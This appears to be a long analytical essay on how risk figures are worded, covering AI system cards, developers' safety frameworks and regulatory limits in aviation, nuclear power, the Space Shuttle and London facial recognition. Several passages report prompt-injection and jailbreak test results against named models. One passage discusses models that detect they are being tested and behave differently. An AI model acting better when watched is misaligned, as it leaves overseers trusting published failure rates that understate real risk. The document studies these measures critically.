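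In September, Gray Swan also ran the Claude models with filters that pass some sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's products do. In a separate coding test, attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests in that test, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An approver needs the 9.26% figure, which covers everything a customer sends to Fable 5.1, because the office can't choose which model replies.

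Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its "most robust Fable-class model to date", which is true in the coding test, where the previous Fable model failed in 9.70% of attempts. But Opus 5 failed in 2.68% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.3%. An approver who reads only the comparison within the Fable class wouldn't learn that Sonnet 5 failed about 30 times less often than the previous Fable model.

### What a zero means

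In July, Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. No attack succeeded when the company's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, shows how attractive a zero is, as prospect theory would predict.

No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a bound ten times lower, but the ten attempts in each scenario are not independent. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, and only with the safeguards in place. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

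Fable 5.1 also had a failure rate of 0% in its browser test, which used 110 scenarios and the same safeguards. The same system card reports a failure rate of 56.87% in a coding test against a stronger automated attacker that had trained on the test scenarios, and 12.80% with an additional safeguard. Anthropic describes this test as highly permissive to the attacker, and few real attackers could practise like this. Still, a supplier could correctly quote 0%, 0.1%, 9.26% or 56.87% from the one report. The choice of test matters far more here than whether the supplier expresses the result as successes or failures.

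### One score for robustness

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports successes instead of failures. In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, the "defender success rate" rose from 96.23% for an earlier model to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra therefore failed 0.21% of the time, almost the same as the 0.2% that Anthropic published in July for a single attempt against Opus 5. The developers used different attacks, so this doesn't show that the models are equally robust. Still, an approver comparing the reports would see a 99.79% success rate in one and a 0.2% failure rate in the other, although the two failure rates are nearly identical.

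If Hunsicker and colleagues' results carry over, the success wording helps Astra slightly when an approver judges it alone. But it also obscures how much the model has improved. An increase in successes from 96.23% to 99.79% sounds modest, even though it means the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Reporting failures would have made OpenAI's progress look more impressive, so habit may explain these choices better than strategy.

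Anthropic's "attack success rate" measures how often a model fails to resist attacks, so a lower figure is better. In the card for an earlier model, Anthropic had to explain that the model's score was the "lowest—that is, best—result" so far. A hurried approver could mistake a high rate for a good result, which is a more basic problem than a framing effect.

OpenAI's 99.79% is an average over queries, so it doesn't show how failures cluster. If attackers made a hundred attempts against each target, the chance of at least one success against a given target could range from 0.21%, if all the failures fell on the same few targets, to 21%, if no target failed more than once. If the attempts were independent, it would be 19%. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test the model, but an approver can't determine from the internal score alone what a persistent attacker could achieve.

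OpenAI does report repeated attempts for jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model into giving harmful help. It counts the model as successful only if the model resists every attempt in a series, and it shows how the success rate changes with the length of the series. Anthropic uses the same kind of measure but reports the failure rate, so Opus 4.5's 63% failure rate within a hundred attempts would be a 37% success rate in OpenAI's terms.

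OpenAI also uses relative figures. According to the overview of the Astra card, Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview doesn't give the number of flags for either model, so an approver can't work out the absolute reduction.

Google's public safety claims have sometimes contained no numbers. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced Gemini 2.5 as "our most secure model family to date" and left the details to a separate white paper. That description doesn't show how much security improved or what failure rate remains. The same year, Fortune reported that a governance expert had called the safety information in the six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". For a newer Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Anthropic's September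 card gives a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, the lowest of any model from another company. Gray Swan ran the test, but an approver should still be a little careful with a figure that a competitor chose to publish.

### Wrong answers as a share of what?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a "hallucination rate" to measure how often models guess when they lack a fact. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those where it responded that it didn't know. If a model had a hypothetical rate of 59%, a reader could easily think that 59% of all its answers were false.

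The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it doesn't answer correctly. A model with a hallucination rate of 59% that answered 60% of questions correctly would give wrong answers to about 24% of all questions (0.59 × 40%). If it answered 80% correctly at the same rate, it would give wrong answers to about 12%.

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the model gets 600 right and 236 wrong, and declines to answer the other 164. Three rates describe this result:

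| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 236 ÷ 400 | 59% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 236 ÷ 1,000 | 24% |
| Wrong answers among questions the model answered | 236 ÷ 836 | 28% |

The 28% figure is the relevant one for someone who reads the model's answers without checking them. The 59% figure measures how badly the model recognises the limits of its knowledge, and it can rise even when a model gets better. If an update let this model correctly answer 100 of the questions it used to decline, it would still give 236 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 59% to 79%.

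For the same reason, an approver can't tell from the rate which of two models makes more mistakes. If one model has a rate of 50% and another 4%, the first would give fewer wrong answers only if it missed less than a twelfth as many questions, which would be hard to achieve. With closer rates, the model with the higher rate could easily give fewer wrong answers.

In its September card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor when neither had access to other sources. It gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. A supplier could truthfully advertise only the increase in correct answers, and a rival could cite only the increase in wrong ones. Anthropic reports both, along with a net score that was slightly lower than the predecessor's but within the margin of error.

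The choice of cut-off can affect a rate as much as the choice of denominator. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had a judge model score test transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model suspected a test and let this influence what it did. It reported that 43% scored 6 or higher, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Transcripts with weaker signs, scored 2 to 5, don't count towards the 43%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) finds the wording confusing and objects that Anthropic says little about how such suspicion changes the model's behaviour. This effect matters for other figures too, because if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its failure rate at work will be higher than the published rate, however that rate is worded.

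### Right once or right every time

A developer can also choose whether to report average or consistent performance. Suppose a model reads 97% of invoices correctly on a single try, and its mistakes are scattered at random. If a tester counts an invoice as a success only when the model reads it correctly on all five tries, the score falls to 86%. If the model instead always fails on the same 3% of invoices, both scores are 97%.

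For an office agent that reads the same supplier's invoices every week, the stricter score matters more, because a clerk can stop checking only if the agent gets them right every time. If a clerk checks every invoice, the single-try rate is a better guide to how many corrections to expect. An approver would learn only from the stricter score that an agent which handled an invoice correctly in a demonstration may get a similar one wrong the next week.

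A test score doesn't show how often a model fails at ordinary work if the test concentrates on known weaknesses. OpenAI built its tests of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. An approver who skips the warning might think the model is much worse than it is. If OpenAI left out the hard cases, the rate would look better, but the approver would learn less about where the model fails.

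### How the reports compare

The table covers the main tests of resistance to attack. Google's entry comes from Anthropic's report.

| Developer and test | Wording | Attempts | Comparator | Denominator | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Gray Swan test | Failure | 1, 10 and 15 | Other Claude models and rivals | Attacks in 37 scenarios | None in the text |
| Anthropic, coding test | Failure | 200 per scenario | Other Claude models | All attempts, and also 40 scenarios | None in the text |
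| OpenAI, internal prompt injection test | Success | Average per query | Earlier OpenAI model | Queries with an attack | None in the text |
| OpenAI, fixed set of jailbreaks | Success | One per prompt | Earlier OpenAI models | Prompts meant to break earlier models | 95% |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Failure | 15 | Claude and other models | Attacks in the Gray Swan test | None in the text |

The missing intervals matter because some of the tests are small. VentureBeat reports that attackers eventually broke through Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases in a test of screen-based work, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number used in Anthropic's later tests of this kind. If this test also had 14, the 95% interval around the 78.6% runs from about 52% to 92%, and the decimal place suggests far more precision than the test can provide.

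Readers can sometimes calculate an interval themselves. Anthropic reports that five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs of the Gray Swan test against Fable 5.1. That is a rate of 0.07%, with an interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.16% if the runs were independent. Because failures cluster, the true uncertainty is larger. Few approvers will do this calculation.

Mistakes in testing can matter more than either wording or chance. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking", meaning without extra reasoning before the answer, had used thinking. The published failure rate for Opus 5 without thinking in the screen-based test was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, with the correct setting. The filters had also changed, but the rate with thinking went down over the same period, so correcting the setting is probably the main reason for the ninefold increase. An approver who planned to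 run the model without thinking, to save time or money, would have relied on a rate that was much too low.

These system cards are good evidence of how developers present reliability to outsiders, but they can't show whether the presentation affected a decision to release a model. They are written for the public, and none of them show what the approvers inside the companies saw, which may have been a different summary with other wording or more detail. Anthropic says that outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions, and OpenAI requires models to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times after its release on September 3, correcting some health results and adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz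 (2026) complains that readers can't tell how much higher the results on biological risk would have needed to be to reach the next threshold.

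## How approval rules state acceptable risk

An office could write its own rule for approving AI agents. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would pass a rule that requires a rate below 1%, but fail one that requires it to make no more mistakes than a clerk with a 0.1% error rate. If the rule requires only an "acceptable" error rate, the approver has to decide what that means. Whoever drafts the rule chooses between absolute and relative risk before any supplier does.

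The rules for AI mostly state acceptable risk in words, while aviation and nuclear power have used numbers for decades. These rules show what approvers have to judge, but not whether the wording influenced their decisions.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Under version 3.4, in force since July, staff experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

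For each threat, the report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. The policy sets no maximum probability and no period over which to measure the risk, so two approvers with the same estimate of the danger could reach different decisions about the release.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had stricter wording. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy listed the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The company dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer that paused alone might leave AI development to careless ones. Its approvers may now also consider marginal risk, meaning how much Anthropic's models add to the danger from other developers'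 models.

Suppose 25 similar companies together create a 5% chance of a catastrophe within ten years, and each contributes 0.2 percentage points. An approver who looks only at her own company's share might accept 0.2 points in exchange for large benefits. If all 25 approvers reason this way, the world faces the full 5% risk. This is another case of narrow bracketing, across companies instead of tasks.

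Anthropic guards against this in two ways. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution is small, and the board and the Trust must both approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. The approvers should therefore see figures for both absolute and marginal risk, or at least descriptions of both.

The numbers in the policy describe what models can do, not how likely they are to cause harm. One threshold, for models that dramatically speed up AI research, is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one in the policy's example.

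The comparator matters here too. Suppose human researchers alone would now achieve only a threefold gain, because the easy improvements have run out, and AI brings the total back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but progress is no faster than in the past. In July, Anthropic clarified that this would not meet the threshold. The company reasons that progress might continue at the old pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

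### Risk in words

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses words to state its main conclusions about misalignment, meaning harmful goals or behaviour that the developer didn't intend. It calls severe misalignment that is pervasive but still unknown "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Readers can disagree about how much risk this wording allows. One might take the two phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 70% chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a risk of 0.3%. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves 4.5%, or 15 times as much. A fixed scale would reduce such disagreements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10% and "unlikely" for up to 33%. But even on that scale, the first phrase would cover both 1% and 10%.

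The rating of "very unlikely" rests on four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger rating, provided they don't share a flaw. For example, if the models behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested, more than one line of evidence could fail at once. The report lists this possibility among its limitations.

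### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Employees report on a model's capabilities and safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision, and a committee of the board can reverse it.

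Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI can release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework puts a number on the size of the harm but not on its probability. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally leaving out the level of assurance and so not committing the company to much.

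Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows a relative test. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to Astra, a model that could be very good at hacking, and concluded that it could not "rule out" critical capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This wording is more cautious than "we found critical capabilities" because uncertainty alone can trigger the finding. But ruling something out requires a standard of proof because, as Kaur showed, rarer harms take far larger tests to rule out. Without such a standard, an approver who reads "cannot rule out" can't tell whether the danger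 is likely or the test was too small. The finding did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, a model that reached such a level needed a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The model could not be generally released until an appropriate corporate governance body judged the case adequate. The current version, 3.1, adds a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

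The decisive words for an approver at any of these companies are "justified", "sufficiently" and "adequate". Earlier experiments on wording mostly used percentages, which participants could convert between success and failure rates, but an approver cannot do this with "adequate".

### What auditors must report

Outside auditors could tell approvers things that their own staff have missed or played down. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they have since agreed to:

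| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

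None of these commitments specifies what an auditor must measure or what an approver must read before a release. An auditor could report a failure rate, a comparison with last year's model, or a statement that the company followed its own procedures, and any of these would seem to meet the commitments. Stan also points out that the audits have no deadline.

Anthropic's policy is more specific about outside review. The reviewers must judge whether a Risk Report contains enough information and sound reasoning, say where they disagree, and publish their findings. The policy requires this review only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers have 30 days, and the approvers may decide before the review is finished. Anthropic also plans to have outsiders check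 about once a year whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits. An approver would still need to know which risk figure the audit should contain.

### Acceptable risk in law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable". For most such systems, the provider judges this itself. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The provider chooses the numbers for these thresholds, as long as they suit the system's purpose.

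Providers must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. If the office agent fell under this rule, its provider could declare that it is 99.5% accurate per task. Requiring "accuracy" encourages providers to report a success rate, and they don't have to state how many failures a buyer with 200 tasks a day should expect. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

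Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a developer whose model is powerful enough to pose large-scale risks must define measurable risk tiers, explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Developers can define the tiers by capabilities alone, so a measurable tier might not include a probability of harm. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar California law.

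American federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, assess its expected benefits and possible harms, and have someone accept the risk, much as an authorizing official does. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate, which is understandable for a rule that covers both medical devices and benefit claims. As a result, two agencies with identical test results can reach opposite decisions and both comply.

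Britain sets its safety standard for self-driving vehicles by comparison with human drivers. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorises the vehicles, guided by a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads that are safer than they would be without the vehicles.

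A self-driving car can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. Suppose average drivers cause 1 injury per million miles, careful drivers cause 0.5, and the car causes 0.7. Replacing average drivers with the car would prevent 0.3 injuries per million miles, but the car would still be less safe than a careful driver. Someone also has to convert "careful and competent" into an injury rate, and official accident statistics don't list careful drivers separately. How strict the rule is depends largely on the rate they choose.

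### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

Under the aviation rule for equipment on large passenger aircraft, a failure that would usually destroy the plane and kill many people must be "extremely improbable". American and European guidance interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure is absolute and applies to each type of failure separately.

The guidance explains how this absolute limit was originally set relative to the safety record of older planes. Serious accidents from technical and operational causes had happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them involved failures of the plane's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-related accident per ten million hours. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance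 equally among them.

| Same limit, stated differently | One type of failure | All 100 types |
|---|---|---|
| Per flight hour | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Over the life of one plane (60,000 hours) | 1 in 17,000 | 0.6% |
| Expected in a fleet flying 50 million hours a year | One every 20 years | Five a year |

A limit stated as one in a billion sounds much safer than one stated as five crashes a year. The table shows what the rule would permit, and actual planes often do better than that.

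An hourly limit can also make a faster agent look worse. The office agent makes 0.125 mistakes an hour if it spreads its 200 tasks over eight hours. A version that finished them in one hour would make one mistake an hour, eight times as many, despite having the same error rate per task. For an agent, a limit per task or per year of work would usually make more sense.

### A thousandth of other risks

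In 1986, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals for nuclear plants relative to other risks people face. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

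Regulators convert these goals into absolute risks by assuming that other accidents kill about five in 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer about two in 1,000. That gives limits of one in two million a year for a prompt death and one in 500,000 for a cancer death. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, the cancer goal would permit an average of 0.2 deaths a year, or eight over 40 years. People might well accept this limit more easily if it is described as "a thousandth of the cancer risk you already have" than as "eight deaths".

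A relative goal also changes when the risk it is compared with changes. If deaths from other accidents doubled, a reactor could become twice as dangerous and still meet the goal. Marginal risk in AI has the same problem, because a company's contribution can look smaller when its competitors become more reckless. The commission uses the numbers to guide its regulations and does not require each plant to meet them to get a licence.

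| Rule | Who decides | Comparison | Unit of exposure | Numerical limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Benefits, and sometimes other developers | Not fixed | None |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Mostly absolute | Not fixed | None |
| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance body | Mostly absolute | Not fixed | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider | Absolute | Not fixed | Test thresholds that the provider chooses |
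| EU code of practice | Developer | Absolute | Not fixed | Tiers that the developer chooses |
| US federal memorandum | Agency | Benefits | Not fixed | None |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Transport secretary | Human drivers | Not fixed | None |
| Aviation | Aviation regulator | Absolute | Flight hour, for each type of failure | About 1 in a billion |
| Nuclear safety goals | Nuclear regulator | Other accidents and cancers | Year, for an average person nearby | 0.1% of other risks |

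### Should AI rules have a number?

The best argument for a number is that people can tell when someone has broken it. Anthropic's first policy required tests at three-month intervals, and in its history of the policy Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late. Nobody could catch a company being three days short of "adequate". A number also forces whoever sets it to decide how much risk a benefit is worth before a finished product and an impatient sales team are waiting. (Whether this makes approvers less sensitive to wording is a question for experiments.)

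In an example from *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a company might require that its model not raise the probability of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. An approver could compare this limit with the model's benefits or with limits in other industries, but could not do so with a rule that only requires risk to be "sufficiently minimized."

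The probability is hard to estimate because no AI system has caused the kind of catastrophe these policies cover, so there are no past cases to count. Testing can't provide the estimate either. By the rule of three, showing that a system causes fewer than one catastrophe per billion hours would take three billion hours of operation without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

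Aircraft engineers can estimate a very low failure rate without waiting to observe it, by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. If a plane has three computers that each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. But if a shared fault disables all three once in a million hours, the true risk is about 1,000 times higher. Three copies of one AI model are likely to share faults because they have the same training. Aircraft engineers generally don't assign a failure probability to software. They follow stricter development and checking procedures when a software error would be more dangerous.

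Anthropic's experience with its own numbers supports this objection. Its first policy required tests with a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model couldn't develop a dangerous capability between rounds of testing. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the buffer, and the company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It then dropped the figure because the science was not mature enough for confident predictions. By February 2026, Anthropic was writing that ruling out one of its capability thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A numerical limit could make such an assessment look objective without improving it, and an analyst who wants a model released can usually find assumptions that bring the estimate under the limit.

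Defenders of numbers can reply that verbal rules also depend on estimates. An approver who calls a risk "low" has a rough probability in mind, but unless they state it, nobody can check it or notice that a colleague means one ten times larger. Nuclear regulators also had difficulty estimating risk. In 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary of a major reactor accident study after outside reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission still set numerical safety goals in 1986.

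Uncertain estimates can also be useful if the approver sees the whole range. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of severe harm over a year, and experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 10%. The approver can see from this range that the evidence doesn't show that the model meets the limit, though she still has to decide what to do. She might not see this if the report called the risk "low" instead.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies use a risk limit to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, then base most release decisions on tests of those capabilities. This seems sensible for catastrophic risks, as long as companies publish their reasoning for how the risk limit led to the tests' pass marks. Otherwise an approver will know that a model has passed, but not how much risk a pass allows.

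The objection is much weaker for ordinary failures. An office can count misfiled invoices, and after a few thousand tasks it will have a decent estimate of the agent's error rate. It therefore has little excuse for a rule that only requires the risk to be "acceptable". A better rule would limit the number of failures in a year of normal work, define what counts as a failure, and set a separate, lower limit for payments to the wrong supplier.

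## Case histories of rival risk figures

An approver with a numerical limit still needs a risk estimate to compare with it, and may receive several. In the 1980s, NASA's estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk differed by a factor of a thousand. London's police can truthfully report the same false alerts from their facial recognition cameras as 0.0003% or 0.5%. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, can report 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, or 0.2 fewer per million miles. People at NASA disagreed about how dangerous the Shuttle was. The dispute in London has been largely about what to count, and Waymo's critics mostly question the comparison with human drivers.

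### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones.

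Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. At 1 in 100, it would lose one about every three months. Restating the managers' figure this way makes it much easier to compare with experience, though it adds no information. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's two boosters. Daily launches at that rate would have produced a failure every three or four weeks. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

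NASA officials answered that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The wording also hides the disagreement about the Shuttle's reliability, because success rates of 99% and 99.999% are both very close to 1.

The split wasn't simply between managers and engineers. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

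| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies at least one surprise per engine every 500 missions, not counting the problems NASA already knew about.

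The officials who cleared each launch at Flight Readiness Reviews seem to have relied less on any of these probabilities than on the success of earlier flights. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight it had eaten a third of a radius into a ring, and a test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the erosion to a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge. The engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint. Both descriptions use the same measurement, but "safety factor" falsely implies that the design allowed for erosion.

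NASA also changed what counted as a failure. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA counted only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An approver who saw only the figure of zero failures would not have known about the cracks.

Before Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, the flight record could not have settled the argument. The chance of 24 successful flights in a row is 79% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and almost 100% at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The accident was much stronger evidence, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' figure but only 1 in 4,000 at the managers'. In July 2005, after the loss of Columbia, The New York Times (2005) reported two losses in 113 flights, or 1 in 57, compared with Feynman's estimate of around 1%.

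NASA later found that the Shuttle had become ten times safer over the 30 years since its first flight, according to collectSPACE. The programme manager, John Shannon, said there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. He was right about the exact number, but rockets' track record was enough to make 1 in 100,000 look very doubtful.

This dispute was about the risk itself, since no change of wording could reconcile 1 in 100 with 1 in 100,000. Feynman suggested that managers either wanted to reassure the government that funded them or sincerely believed their figure because they didn't communicate with their engineers. He thought the figure's worst effect was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly, including Christa McAuliffe, a teacher who died on Challenger. He didn't show that anyone chose to fly, or approved a launch, because of how NASA expressed the risk.

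### Facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers to possible matches. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six and analysed 42 alerts for their University of Essex review, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*.

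| What happened after the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers judged that the faces did not match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| An identity check showed that the match was wrong | 14 |
| An identity check showed that the match was right | 8 |

These counts support several error rates. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019), in the trade magazine Police Professional, called the system 81% inaccurate because only eight of the 42 alerts led to a confirmed match. It also reported that the police attacked the findings. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 64% were the wrong person. Reviewers of a similar trial in South Wales had counted an alert as false if the officers watching the screen rejected it, which would give an error rate of 38% here. Other evaluators divided false alerts by all the faces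 scanned, which gives a tiny rate because the cameras scan thousands of faces an hour and rarely raise an alert.

The 81% error rate is an upper limit because it counts all 20 unchecked alerts as wrong, and Fussey and Murray warn against reading their figures that way. If all 20 were right, the error rate would be 33%. Most of the matches that officers believed and could check turned out to be wrong, so officers judged matches poorly and probably rejected some correct ones too.

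The police now publish counts for every deployment, and the "false alert rate" in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) divides false alerts by the number of faces seen. On 9 January in Croydon, one of nine alerts was false. That is 11% of alerts, but the record gives 0.01%, because the cameras scanned 7,720 faces. The table shows both rates for January to August, calculated from the record's totals. It compares them with figures from an early deployment at Oxford Circus, described in The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*, and from a different force's pilot at London railway stations, criticised in the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

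| | Oxford Circus, early 2020 | Metropolitan Police, January–August 2026 | Railway stations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 8,600 | about 4 million | over 330,000 |
| Alerts | 8 | about 2,370 | 1 |
| False alerts | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.08% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 87.5% | 0.5% | 100% |

The last two columns show that the share of faces is a poor measure of whether the cameras work. Cameras that never raised an alert would score 0%, the best possible result. The railway pilot found none of the people it was meant to find, yet it scored as well on this measure as a system whose alerts were almost always right.

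The share of faces matters to a passer-by because it measures how likely the cameras are to flag her by mistake. The share of alerts matters more to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. An approver needs both, as well as the number of wanted people the cameras miss, which neither rate includes. The police record lists about 37 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were false, false alerts would rise from 0.5% to about 2% of all alerts.

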